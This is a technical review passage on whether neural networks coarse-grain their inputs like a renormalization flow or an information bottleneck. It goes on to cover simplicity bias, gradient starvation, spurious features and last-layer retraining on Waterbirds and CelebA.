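In the two-dimensional Ising model, magnetization has the lowest scaling dimension, 1/8. If the buffer is as long as the circumference, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.8. For the energy, with Δ = 1, the same formula would give about 290,000. The buffer filters out everything except the most RG-relevant quantity because the others fade much faster across it. Gordon and colleagues checked the theory numerically on a cylinder only three spins around. T was completely random up to the predicted threshold. Above it, T followed the magnetization at the block's edge, closely matching the theory.

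The equivalence therefore holds when compression is strong, the system is critical with short-range interactions, and the target lies beyond a wide buffer. For one simple case, a continuous Gaussian field, they say the entire sequence of thresholds can be calculated. They also showed that Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method is the limit of the information bottleneck as β goes to infinity with the number of coarse variables fixed.

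### Repeated compression in the Gaussian case

Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, allow any target but require X and Y to be jointly Gaussian, with finitely many dimensions. They proved that compressing X optimally with weight β₁, and then compressing the result optimally with weight β₂, is equivalent to a single optimal compression with

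β = β₁β₂/(β₁ + β₂ − 1)

RG steps combine in a similar way. Coarsening by a factor of 2 and then 3 is the same as coarsening by a factor of 6. The corresponding factor for the bottleneck is b = β/(β − 1), and the factors for successive steps also multiply.

The input described earlier has a strong direction that enters at β = 1.25 and a weak one that enters at β = 10. If we compress it repeatedly with β = 20, the combined β is 10.3 after two steps and 7.0 after three, so the third step erases the weak direction. The strong direction isn't erased until the 32nd step. Repeated gentle compression therefore removes features in order, starting with those least informative about the target.

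Kline and Palmer suggest that where this property holds, one could train a network with a bottleneck objective layer by layer instead of all at once. They proved the property only for Gaussian variables, and ordinary networks don't have a bottleneck objective.

Textbook RG often uses a hard cutoff, which removes all detail below a certain length and leaves the rest untouched. The Gaussian bottleneck adds noise instead, so it can blur a direction before erasing it. Some versions of RG use a soft cutoff of this kind, and Kline and Palmer also showed that the Gaussian bottleneck meets the requirements for one. The correspondence does not cover hard cutoffs or the non-Gaussian critical points for which RG is most useful, such as that of the two-dimensional Ising model.

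In this correspondence, the information a direction carries about Y plays the role of length scale. The bottleneck favours large-scale patterns only if they carry more information about Y than small-scale ones. Suppose Y is a cat's breed, and the texture of the fur reveals more about it than the outline of the body. As β falls, the Gaussian bottleneck would drop the outline first and keep the texture, while averaging over blocks of pixels would blur the texture and keep the outline.

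## Do trained networks behave like a renormalization flow?

Mehta and Schwab's mapping between Boltzmann machines and the renormalization group (RG) holds regardless of what the machine has learned, so we need experiments to find out whether training produces an RG flow. The first tests used the two-dimensional Ising model because physicists know how it should behave. Its RG flow moves away from the critical temperature (about 2.27 in the usual units), towards order if it starts below that temperature and towards disorder if it starts above.

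### Boltzmann machines trained on magnets

In *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) trained restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) on grids of 10 × 10 spins at 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They gave a trained machine a new grid, computed the hidden units, reconstructed the grid from them, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. A second network, trained to recognise temperatures, estimated the temperature of each reconstruction.

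The temperature moved towards the critical value from both ends of the range, which is the opposite of an RG flow. It arrived within several reconstructions when starting from the coldest grids and after about 50 from the hottest. The same happened when the training data excluded temperatures near the critical one. The researchers suggest that critical grids attract the flow because they contain clusters of every size, and so combine the features of all temperatures. But with 225 or 400 hidden units for 100 spins, the flow passed the critical point and continued towards high temperatures, where the spins are nearly random.

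Funai and Giataganas (2018), in *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with a magnetic field and found that the flow approached the states with the highest specific heat, which take the most energy to warm by one degree. Without a field, these states coincide with the critical point. The machines may therefore have picked up this property of the grids rather than anything directly connected to RG fixed points.

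Repeated reconstruction also keeps the number of spins the same, as de Mello Koch and colleagues point out, so it isn't obviously coarse-graining. To test the reconstructed grids at different length scales, they measured correlations between spins (scaling dimension 1/8), which reflect large-scale structure, and between local energies (scaling dimension 1), which depend more on small-scale structure. The reconstructions closely matched the theory for spins but not for energies, where the estimated dimension never settled. The same calculation on real Ising grids of about this size gave an energy dimension of 1.01 to 1.02, so grid size doesn't explain the mismatch.

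A second set of tests used stacked RBMs, treating each layer as a possible RG step. In a stack of 1,024, 256 and 64 units, the top units came to depend mostly on compact patches of spins, as they would under RG. But the temperatures did not match those under RG. Three successive RG steps gave grids with temperatures of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11. In a stack of three RBMs, inputs at the critical temperature led to a high temperature that then stayed the same. Inputs at a temperature of 2 led to the same jump, although a true RG flow would have made them more ordered.

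The RBMs thus reproduced some of the magnet's large-scale patterns without following its renormalization flow. Few researchers still use RBMs, and these were trained only to reproduce their data, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Gong and Xia (2022) claim a proof for ordinary feedforward networks in a later paper, *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*. They show that a coupling defined on the network's outputs tends to zero during training, as the coupling of an Ising chain does under RG. But this match with RG comes from their assumptions. They assume that the best value of every weight is zero, and a network with such weights gives the same output for every input. The proof also contains a function that they are free to choose, and they choose it so that the coupling ends at zero.

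### How much of each mode a network learns

The strongest recent theory starts from very wide networks. If we draw the weights at random, the network's outputs for any set of inputs have a nearly Gaussian joint distribution. A random function of this kind is called a Gaussian process. Its kernel K(x,x′) measures how strongly the outputs for x and x′ vary together. In the simplest limit, training the network is equivalent to Gaussian-process regression, a standard method for fitting functions to noisy data.

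Any function the network can compute is a sum of modes, fixed patterns over the space of inputs. One mode might be a slow trend across all the inputs, and another a rapid alternation between similar inputs. The kernel determines the modes and gives each one an eigenvalue λ, which is the variance of the mode's coefficient across randomly initialized networks. Modes with a large λ therefore tend to be strong even before training.

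Suppose there are N training examples and the method allows for noise of variance σ² in each label. The data then determine each mode's coefficient with an error variance of about σ²/N. Regression weighs this error against the variance λ that it expected beforehand, and on average the network learns a fraction

λ/(λ + σ²/N)

of the mode's true coefficient. With σ² = 1, this gives:

| Eigenvalue λ | Fraction learned from 1,000 examples | Fraction learned from 10,000 examples |
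|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 9% |

This formula never reaches zero for a positive λ, whereas the Gaussian information bottleneck gives a direction no weight below its threshold. A weak mode is still learned slightly, and more strongly with more data.

The formula describes the function the network computes from input to output. It does not describe the hidden layers, so a pattern almost absent from the output could still be easy to read from a hidden layer's representation.

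### Integrating out the weak modes

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, build an RG from these modes. They number the modes from the largest eigenvalue down and assume that the eigenvalues follow a power law, as they do for many real data sets. They assume another power law for the target function:

λₖ ∝ k^−(1+a) and (target coefficient of mode k)² ∝ k^−(1+c)

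If a = 0.2, σ² = 1 and the first eigenvalue is 1, a network trained on 1,000 examples learns at least half of each mode up to about the 316th. With 10,000 examples, the cutoff rises to about the 2,150th mode.

The modes with high numbers play the role of small-scale detail in physics. The three parts of an RG step now take this form:

1. Average over all possible values of the highest-numbered modes, which removes them from the description. Physicists call this integrating out.
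2. Renumber the remaining modes so that the last one has the same number as the last one had before, and rescale their coefficients to match.
3. Record how N/σ² and the strength of any interaction between modes have changed.

In an infinitely wide network trained on squared error, the modes are independent, so removing some has no effect on the rest, and all the change comes from the rescaling in part 2. If there are 1,000 modes with the learning threshold at number 316, and we remove the upper half and stretch the numbering back to 1,000, the threshold moves to number 632. In the new numbering, N/σ² has grown by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3, so it is RG-relevant.

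An earlier RG treatment of these networks also integrated out weak modes but did not rescale. Peraza Coppola and colleagues added rescaling so that they could compare an influence's strength at different resolutions, which is necessary to classify it as RG-relevant or RG-irrelevant. Without rescaling, N/σ² would have stayed the same and could not have been classified as either.

In real networks the modes do interact, because width is finite and many loss functions are not squared errors. The researchers add a weak interaction that depends on the fourth power of the network's errors. With this interaction, removing a weak mode changes the effective settings of the remaining modes. Even when the network learns almost nothing of a weak mode's target value, that mode's fluctuations still affect how well the network learns the strong modes.

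In most physical systems, a weak interaction grows or shrinks by a fixed power of the change in scale. Here the power varies between contributions to the same calculation, because the modes are discrete and the interaction links them in pairs with equal numbers. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the single power with a range, called a scaling interval. In the case they treat in most detail (c = 1 + a), the interval for a = 0.2 runs from 1.4 to 2.4. Each halving of the number of modes then multiplies the interaction's effects by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3, so the interaction is RG-relevant.

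### More data, more similar networks

The flow ends at the learning threshold because the training data largely determine the modes before it. More data moves the threshold to a higher mode number, so fewer modes need removing and the interaction grows less. Two networks that differ only in the strength of their interaction therefore become more alike as N increases, and both approach the simple Gaussian process. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call this a form of universality. The differences fade as the amount of data grows, whereas in a magnet, differences between systems fade as one looks from further away.

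The theory also yields scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as a power of the amount of data. For the Gaussian process, the loss has two main parts:

- The part due to systematic error falls as N^(−c/(1+a)).
- The part due to random variation between trained networks falls as N^(−a/(1+a)).

With a = 0.2 and c = 0.3, ten times as much data reduces the first part to 56% of its previous value and the second to 68%. The interaction adds correction terms that fall faster than this and eventually become negligible. But they also follow power laws, so they can still matter for any realistic amount of data.

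Earlier work on Gaussian processes explained scaling laws of this kind without RG. RG adds corrections and a way to tell in advance which kinds of interaction will matter. Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested the corrections in simulations with the same values of a and c. RG predicted the error in each mode better than the plain Gaussian theory or a simple first-order correction did, and the remaining deviations were largest near the learning threshold.

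In another simulation, they compared systems with 1,000 and 500 training examples. With the same settings, the smaller system made larger errors. They then used the RG equations to calculate a new noise level and interaction strength for the smaller system. After an adjustment for sample size, its errors matched those of the larger system in the modes both systems shared. This is a prediction from the flow, although the researchers call the exercise artificial.

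They leave the comparison with real networks to future work, and several of their assumptions may not hold there. The interaction has to be weak, and the regularization has to be strong, which means training must keep the network from fitting its data too closely. The approximation also predicts the same error on training data as on new data, so it can't explain overfitting or why some networks generalize better than others.

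### Is there a late coarse-graining phase?

Another proposal is that the flow occurs over the course of training. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. In double descent, as a network gets larger or trains for longer, its error on new data falls, rises as the network overfits, and then falls again. De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) propose in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* that the late improvement in both cases is the compression phase of the information bottleneck, and that grokking, double descent and compression all reflect a slow coarse-graining that follows a quick phase of curve fitting.

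They trained small two-layer transformers on division modulo 96 and on combining permutations of five objects. In the division task, the training error was nearly zero after about 5,000 steps, but the network generalized fully only after about 100,000. Around the time the network had fitted its training data, the error on new data began its second fall and the estimate of I(X;T) began to drop. In the permutation task, the same changes happened together at about 100,000 steps, and generalization was complete several hundred thousand steps later. In both tasks, the two layers began to compress at about the same time.

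The match between the three curves in these experiments is weaker evidence for the proposed link than it might seem. The grokking and double-descent curves both measure the same network's performance on the same test examples, so they were bound to turn at about the same time. The estimate of I(X;T) is separate evidence, but de Mello Koch and Ghosh don't state how they obtained it. The choice of estimator can decide whether a compression phase appears, as the dispute over tanh networks showed.

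Even a reliable drop would show only that compression and generalization occur together on two small artificial tasks. To test whether one causes the other, researchers would have to intervene on the compression, as Yu did in GPT-2. Saxe and colleagues' linear network is also a counterexample to a general rule, because it suppressed irrelevant inputs while still fitting the data.

The connection to RG is an analogy. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each. Other researchers have found that the number of regions falls late in training, and de Mello Koch and Ghosh compare this with the loss of RG-irrelevant parameters. They explain that regions can disappear when boundaries stop crossing, leave the input space or merge. But they did not count regions in their experiments, or measure any coupling, fixed point or scaling exponent that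 could show whether the late phase follows an RG flow.

### Data with a built-in hierarchy

Nobody knows the correct coarse description of photographs or text, so it is hard to check whether a network has found it. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by generating data from a model with known rules, the random hierarchy model. Several different groups of high-level features can represent the same class, several different groups of lower-level features can represent the same high-level feature, and so on down to the input. Groups that represent the same feature are synonyms, and the correct coarse-graining replaces each group with the feature it represents.

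Deep networks learned to do something similar. Their internal representations became insensitive to swapping synonyms at about the amount of data at which the networks mastered the task. That amount is roughly n·mᴸ examples for n classes, m synonyms per feature and L levels. With eight classes, eight synonyms per feature, three levels and groups of two, about 4,100 examples are enough, out of almost 17 million possible inputs.

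This is better evidence of learned coarse-graining than a resemblance between curves, because the researchers knew which details the network should ignore. But it doesn't favour RG over the information bottleneck. Swapping synonyms never changes the label, so under both theories a network should discard the difference. A representation that is insensitive to the swap may also still contain a trace of which synonym was present, in which case the detail is hard to read but not erased.

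In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, coarse features do not always outlast fine ones. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to an example and let the model remove it. With little noise, the class survived and small details changed. Beyond a certain noise level, the chance of recovering the original class dropped suddenly, while low-level details continued to fade gradually, so the model could produce an image of a different class that kept some details of the original. The researchers derived this for hierarchical data and saw the same behaviour in a model trained on ImageNet. The experiment concerns noise in the input, though, and doesn't show what successive layers of a classifier discard.

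### No agreed scale

Scale means distance in a magnet, but researchers have used at least five different substitutes for neural networks, with no standard way to convert between them. *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence* (Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary, 2022) uses two. Scale is the resolution of the data in one version of its renormalization and the spread of the network's random weights in the other. Both versions apply to untrained networks with one hidden layer. *A Renormalization Group Framework for Scale-Invariant Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Liaw, 2025) treats layers as renormalization steps by analogy and proposes a way to train networks towards scale-invariant features. Because this method aims for such features, it can't show whether ordinary networks acquire them.

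| Work | What plays the role of scale | What supports the link to RG |
|---|---|---|
| Iso and colleagues | Number of reconstructions | Measurements, but the flow runs in the opposite direction |
| de Mello Koch and colleagues | Number of reconstructions, or layers in a stack | Measurements that match RG only in part |
| Erbin and colleagues | Data resolution, or spread of the weights | Derivation for untrained networks |
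| Peraza Coppola and colleagues | Position of a mode in the kernel's ranking | Derivation, with simulations |
| de Mello Koch and Ghosh | Training time | Analogy, with measurements of timing |
| Liaw | Layers | Analogy |

Which details count as fine depends on how scale is defined, as in the earlier example of the cat's fur. If scale means a mode's position in the kernel's spectrum, even a visually fine texture could be among the coarsest features, provided its eigenvalue is large.

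A lack of locality causes a similar problem. RG is manageable in physics largely because each part of a system interacts mainly with its neighbours, so averaging over a small block makes sense. Pixels have neighbours, but Erbin and colleagues note that a network's inputs can be arbitrary, and the columns in a table of medical records have no natural order. In a transformer, attention can link the first word of a text directly to the last. The interaction that Peraza Coppola and colleagues study isn't local in the usual sense either, which is partly why they had to replace ordinary scaling dimensions with intervals.

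Most of these comparisons with RG also lead to no new prediction. Layers may coarse-grain their input, but we can't predict from this which feature will disappear, at which layer, or after how much training. Researchers could, however, test the mode theory by measuring a and c for a real network and data set, calculating how the correction to the scaling law should change with the network's width, and training networks of several widths to check.

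## Can either account predict which features will be lost?

A useful theory of what networks discard should predict, before training, the order in which features will be lost. The information bottleneck (IB) ranks features by how many bits they provide about the target per bit about the input. The mode theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues ranks patterns by eigenvalue, which in a linear model is how much a pattern varies across the data. Two invented cases show where these rankings disagree. Their numbers are calculated from the theories' formulas, not taken from published results.

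### A core feature against a spurious one

Suppose the label always equals one feature of the input, called the core feature, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A second feature, like the background in photographs of animals, agrees with the label in 95% of the training data but doesn't determine it. Researchers call such a feature spurious.

Encoding the core feature takes one bit and provides 1 bit of information about the label. Encoding the spurious feature also takes one bit but provides only 0.71 bits, and it adds nothing once the representation contains the core feature. At every finite β above 1, the IB therefore keeps the core feature and drops the spurious one. A probe could still guess the spurious feature with 95% accuracy because the two features usually agree, so the loss would show only on inputs where they disagree.

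In the mode theory, the result also depends on how strongly each feature shows up in the input. Suppose the spurious feature has a variance of 1, while the core feature is a faint detail with a variance of 0.001. A linear model that allows for label noise with a variance of 1 then predicts the label from a weighted sum of the two:

| Training examples | Weight of the core feature | Weight of the spurious feature |
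|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

When the two features disagree, the model follows the spurious one below about 4,700 examples and the core one above that. If both features had a variance of 1, the core feature would have the larger weight at any sample size. So the mode theory allows a model to follow the less predictive feature, and the IB does not.

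### A rare but decisive feature

In the second case, a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs. When it is present, the label is always "yes". Otherwise, the label is a coin toss. A rare symptom that settles a diagnosis is roughly like this.

For small p, recording exactly whether the feature is present takes about p·log₂(e/p) bits, where e ≈ 2.718. This removes one bit of uncertainty in a fraction p of cases, or about p bits on average. Recording the feature is therefore better than ignoring it only if β exceeds about log₂(e/p).

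In a linear model, the same feature is a mode whose eigenvalue is its variance, p(1 − p), if it is independent of the other features. The last column of the table again assumes a noise variance of 1.

| Inputs with the feature | β needed to record it exactly | Variance | Share of its effect learned from 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 | 0.25 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 5.1 | 0.09 | 99% |
| 1% | 8.1 | 0.0099 | 91% |
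| 0.1% | 11.4 | 0.001 | 50% |

As a feature's frequency falls from 10% to 0.1%, the β needed to retain it slightly more than doubles, while its variance falls 90-fold. The two columns have different units, but the IB's penalty grows only with the logarithm of rarity, whereas variance shrinks almost in proportion to frequency. A spectral cutoff, which drops every mode below a set eigenvalue, therefore penalises rare features far more than the IB does.

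The threshold can be slightly lower for a partial record. If the representation flags only a small random share of the inputs with the feature, and never flags an input without it, the threshold is 6.7 at 1% and 10.0 at 0.1%.

The IB penalises rarity only mildly because its code can single out rare cases. The formula for Gaussian variables, 1/ρ², would give a threshold of 101 when those cases make up 1% of the data and 1,001 when they make up 0.1%. An IB analysis that treats the data as Gaussian therefore penalises rarity about as much as a spectral cutoff does.

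Ordinary training corresponds to infinite β, where the information bottleneck would keep even the rarest useful feature. If networks neglect rare features, something else must be the cause. Finite data is an obvious candidate, since a feature present in 0.1% of examples appears about once in 1,000.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derived a similar penalty for clustered data. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters, a cluster with a share π of the data has the eigenvalue v + π. After training, a linear network gives that cluster's direction a weight of π/(v + π). With v = 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5% gets 0.024. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. A small cluster therefore loses most of its influence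 only when the data within clusters are widely scattered. In their experiments, a small ReLU network showed the same dependence on scatter.

### When the easier feature wins

Neither account includes how hard a feature is to compute. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested whether this difficulty matters by training small networks on 256 strings of 32 bits. A weighted sum of the first 16 bits could compute the easy feature. The hard feature required an exclusive-or (XOR) of bits in the second half, which no weighted sum can compute.

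The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. The easy feature carried 0.28 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.53 for the hard one.

Decoders could reliably recover the hard feature only from networks that used it, and nonlinear decoders did barely better than linear ones. But a decoder could recover a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, even from a half of the string that didn't help predict the label. Information about the input bits that determine the hard feature had therefore partly survived, which suggests that the feature was hard to read rather than erased.

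*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) came even closer to the first case. Each input had 50 numbers. For one of them, a single threshold predicted the label with only 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 predicted the label perfectly, but the two classes alternated in seven bands along its range. The simple feature carried no information on a tenth of the examples and was perfect on the rest, so it carried 0.9 bits of information about the label. Each complex feature carried 1 bit.

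The networks reached about 95% accuracy on new data. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, so the networks had ignored all 49 perfect features. A shortage of data or capacity can't explain this, because the same networks reached 100% with the same number of examples once the simple feature was gone. They had also fitted 98% to nearly 100% of their training examples, so they must have learned most of the exceptions in a way that did not generalise.

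The preference also appeared in images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image classifiers relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicle alone.

This tendency is called simplicity bias. Most of the clearest demonstrations use artificial data, partly because earlier work had no general definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They define features rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

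### How one feature starves another

One cause of simplicity bias is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Each example pushes the network's output in proportion to the probability the network still assigns to the wrong answer. With two classes, this push is 0.5 at the start and 0.01 once the network is 99% confident in the right answer. If an easy feature makes the network confident early, the examples then do little to make it learn other features.

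Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this gradient starvation. In their simplified model, every example of a class has one feature, and a fraction also have a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Training stops when the network reaches a chosen confidence from the common feature. The table gives an upper limit on the trained network's confidence when an input has only the rarer feature.

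| Examples of the class with the rarer feature | Training stops at 99% | Training stops at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

The log-odds from the rarer feature are at most its frequency times the log-odds from the common one. The penalty is thus roughly proportional to rarity, like that of a spectral cutoff. This case differs from the diagnosis example, where the rare feature is the only source of information. Here the common feature already identifies the class, so the IB would drop the rarer one as redundant at any frequency.

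Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats. A network trained on these pictures perfectly classified new pictures altered in the same way, but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right. They attribute this to frequency, since brightness separated every pair of classes while whiskers or ear shapes appear in fewer pictures. But brightness is also much easier to compute than ear shape, so the experiment can't separate the effect of frequency from that of ease of computation.

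*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the theory to features of different strengths. It proves that, in very wide networks with two features linked through the training examples, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. In a two-dimensional example, a ReLU network used both coordinates until a small shift of the data made the classes separable by a straight line. It then used only the horizontal position. Spectral decoupling, a penalty on large outputs, restored the second feature, but longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not.

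Lim and colleagues show why this remedy may be incomplete. As the penalty grows, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one it would have with squared error. That boundary also favours features from large clusters, so cross-entropy can't be the only cause of this preference.

### Size can outweigh predictiveness

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Earlier experiments had often mixed the two. They raised availability mainly by amplifying a feature in the input. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier, because some reliance on a spurious feature can be reasonable.

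When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the larger one. When a spurious feature was 64 times as large as the core feature, they relied on it too heavily, even though it was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%. The bias grew with depth, and was small in linear networks and larger in those with ReLU or tanh activations. An image classifier trained on pictures of a circle and a square relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels.

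The researchers also derived a rule for wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of size and predictive strength. Predictive strength is the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within a class. The network can therefore be more sensitive to the weaker predictor if that feature is large enough. The theory is less decisive than the experiments because it assumes very little spread within each class, and because the sensitivities to the two features first differ in the ninth derivative, which suggests a very small effect for small changes in size.

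According to the same theory, linear networks have no such bias, but Lim and colleagues find that linear networks favour common clusters. The results are compatible because the first concerns an advantage in size and the second an advantage in frequency. Lim and colleagues also allow for spread within clusters, and the frequency bias they find disappears as that spread approaches zero.

For a more realistic test, Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two sets of photographs with known spurious features. They measured how closely different labels aligned with the network's strongest modes. The labels that the network had effectively learned, such as one based partly on background, aligned better than the correct labels did. But the researchers had chosen these labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result explains what the network learned without having predicted it.

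Some differences in difficulty do not come from size or frequency. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simplicity can harm a group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious spurious feature, because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

### Features that a network uses but represents weakly

In all these experiments, features competed to predict the same label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by giving each feature its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned to predict both perfectly on new data.

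The easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Learning the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The gap vanished when the researchers also counted every way the layer could encode the four bits, so part of the cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in many ways.

Frequency had a similar effect. When two features were equally difficult but one was present in 50% of the data and the other in 10%, the rarer one accounted for less of the variance. The networks output both with perfect accuracy, so the difference was not visible in their outputs.

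A weakly represented feature can still have a strong effect. Lampinen and colleagues found that it took a smaller push to the activations to flip the network's output for the hard feature than for the easy one, when they pushed along each feature's direction. But when they kept only the two directions in which the activations varied most, the network's accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance, and it stayed there until they kept at least four. A process that keeps only high-variance directions would therefore remove a feature that the network needs.

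Further training can have a similar result. The researchers trained new classifiers on the finished representation, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature.

### What a real prediction would need

The IB's ranking predicts which features a system keeps when the system optimises for information about the target. The promoter algorithm of Gökmen and colleagues does this. In a toy stretch of DNA with five positions, the position where a protein binds provides 0.722 bits about the gene's activity and each of the others provides 0.073. The algorithm maximises this information, so it keeps the binding position. Training a standard classifier need not favour the more informative of two features once either has made the training loss small.

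One possible repair is to replace mutual information with usable information. A linear decoder can extract zero bits from an XOR feature, so the theory would predict that a network keeps the easier feature, as happened in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment. But Shah and colleagues' networks learned their complex features once the simple one was removed. What counts as usable therefore depends on which features training would reach, and the theory would need a separate account of training to determine that.

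The mode theory does better here because its eigenvalues depend on the architecture. Suppose the input consists of 32 fair bits, coded as +1 or −1. A wide, fully connected network with random weights treats all positions alike, so every feature like "is the number of −1s among these four bits odd?" has the same eigenvalue. There are 35,960 such features, and the eigenvalues of all modes must add up to the total variance of the network's output, so each feature can account for at most 0.003% of that variance. A single bit can account for up to 3%, because there are only 32 of them. This calculation is another illustration, but it shows how the architecture can create a bias toward simple features before training begins.

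However, the mode formula assumes squared error and a kernel that stays fixed during training, so it doesn't cover starvation under cross-entropy or changes in the network's own features. The optimiser also matters. Lampinen and colleagues found that training with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons) slightly favoured the hard feature by the end, while plain gradient descent with dropout still favoured the easy one.

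In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) conjecture that trained networks have an implicit cutoff that depends on the data, the architecture and the optimisation together. They point to gaps between eigenvalues and to directions in which activations barely vary as signs of this cutoff. They don't expect a single correct scale. To turn the conjecture into a prediction, researchers would have to calculate the cutoff before training and name the features that fall below it.

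Hermann and Lampinen ran a simple version of this test. In untrained image networks, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. After training on labels that two features predicted equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. But an early advantage did not last when Lampinen and colleagues trained residual networks to report all three features of single objects. The networks learned colour first and shape last, yet shape ended up with the most variance.

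## What happens to rare features and minority groups in trained networks?

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers often use to study bias. Men appear in 42% of the pictures and blond hair in 15%, but only about 1% of the pictures show blond men. A network that has to recognise blond hair can therefore do well on average by treating men as not blond. Three different problems are easy to confuse here:

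- A rare feature is a property that few inputs have, like the decisive symptom in the earlier calculation.
- A small group supplies few training examples, whatever features its members have.
- A shortcut fails for a group when a spurious feature that gives the right answer for most inputs gives the wrong one for that group.

Blond men are a small group, and the shortcut fails for them. But blond hair is not a rare feature, and a network can learn it from the pictures of women. Poor accuracy on blond men is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost information about hair colour.

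### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether such networks still represent the core feature. One of their data sets, Waterbirds, places photographed birds on new backgrounds, and the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures.

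The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the unbalanced data in the usual way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and record the vectors that enter the last layer for a separate set of pictures.
3. Drop pictures from the larger groups until all groups in this set are the same size.
4. Train a new last layer on the recorded vectors.

The new layer computes only weighted sums, so it can reweight features but cannot compute new ones. The table shows average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

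| Data set | Spurious feature | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond or not) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another?) | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments (is a comment toxic?) | Mentions of groups such as Muslims or women | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

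So the core features were often present but had too little weight in the output. The Waterbirds network already made some use of them before retraining, since it classified three quarters of its worst group correctly. Retraining helped less on the two text data sets, where the model was BERT. On CivilComments, the retrained model still misclassified 30% of its worst group.

The balanced pictures alone were not enough to teach the network these features. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all layers from scratch on them, worst-group accuracy reached only 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. They also showed a Waterbirds network the birds on a plain grey background, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained only on such pictures reached 95.5%.

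Retraining the last layer also worked when the earlier layers' training data contained no minority-group examples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. But these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. Without that pretraining, retraining the last layer on Waterbirds gave only 53.9%, while retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds gave 88.7%. The Waterbirds result therefore mostly shows that features learned from a large, varied data set remain after further training on a small, biased one. CelebA is better evidence that networks learn the core feature from biased data, because the method reached 85.0% there without ImageNet.

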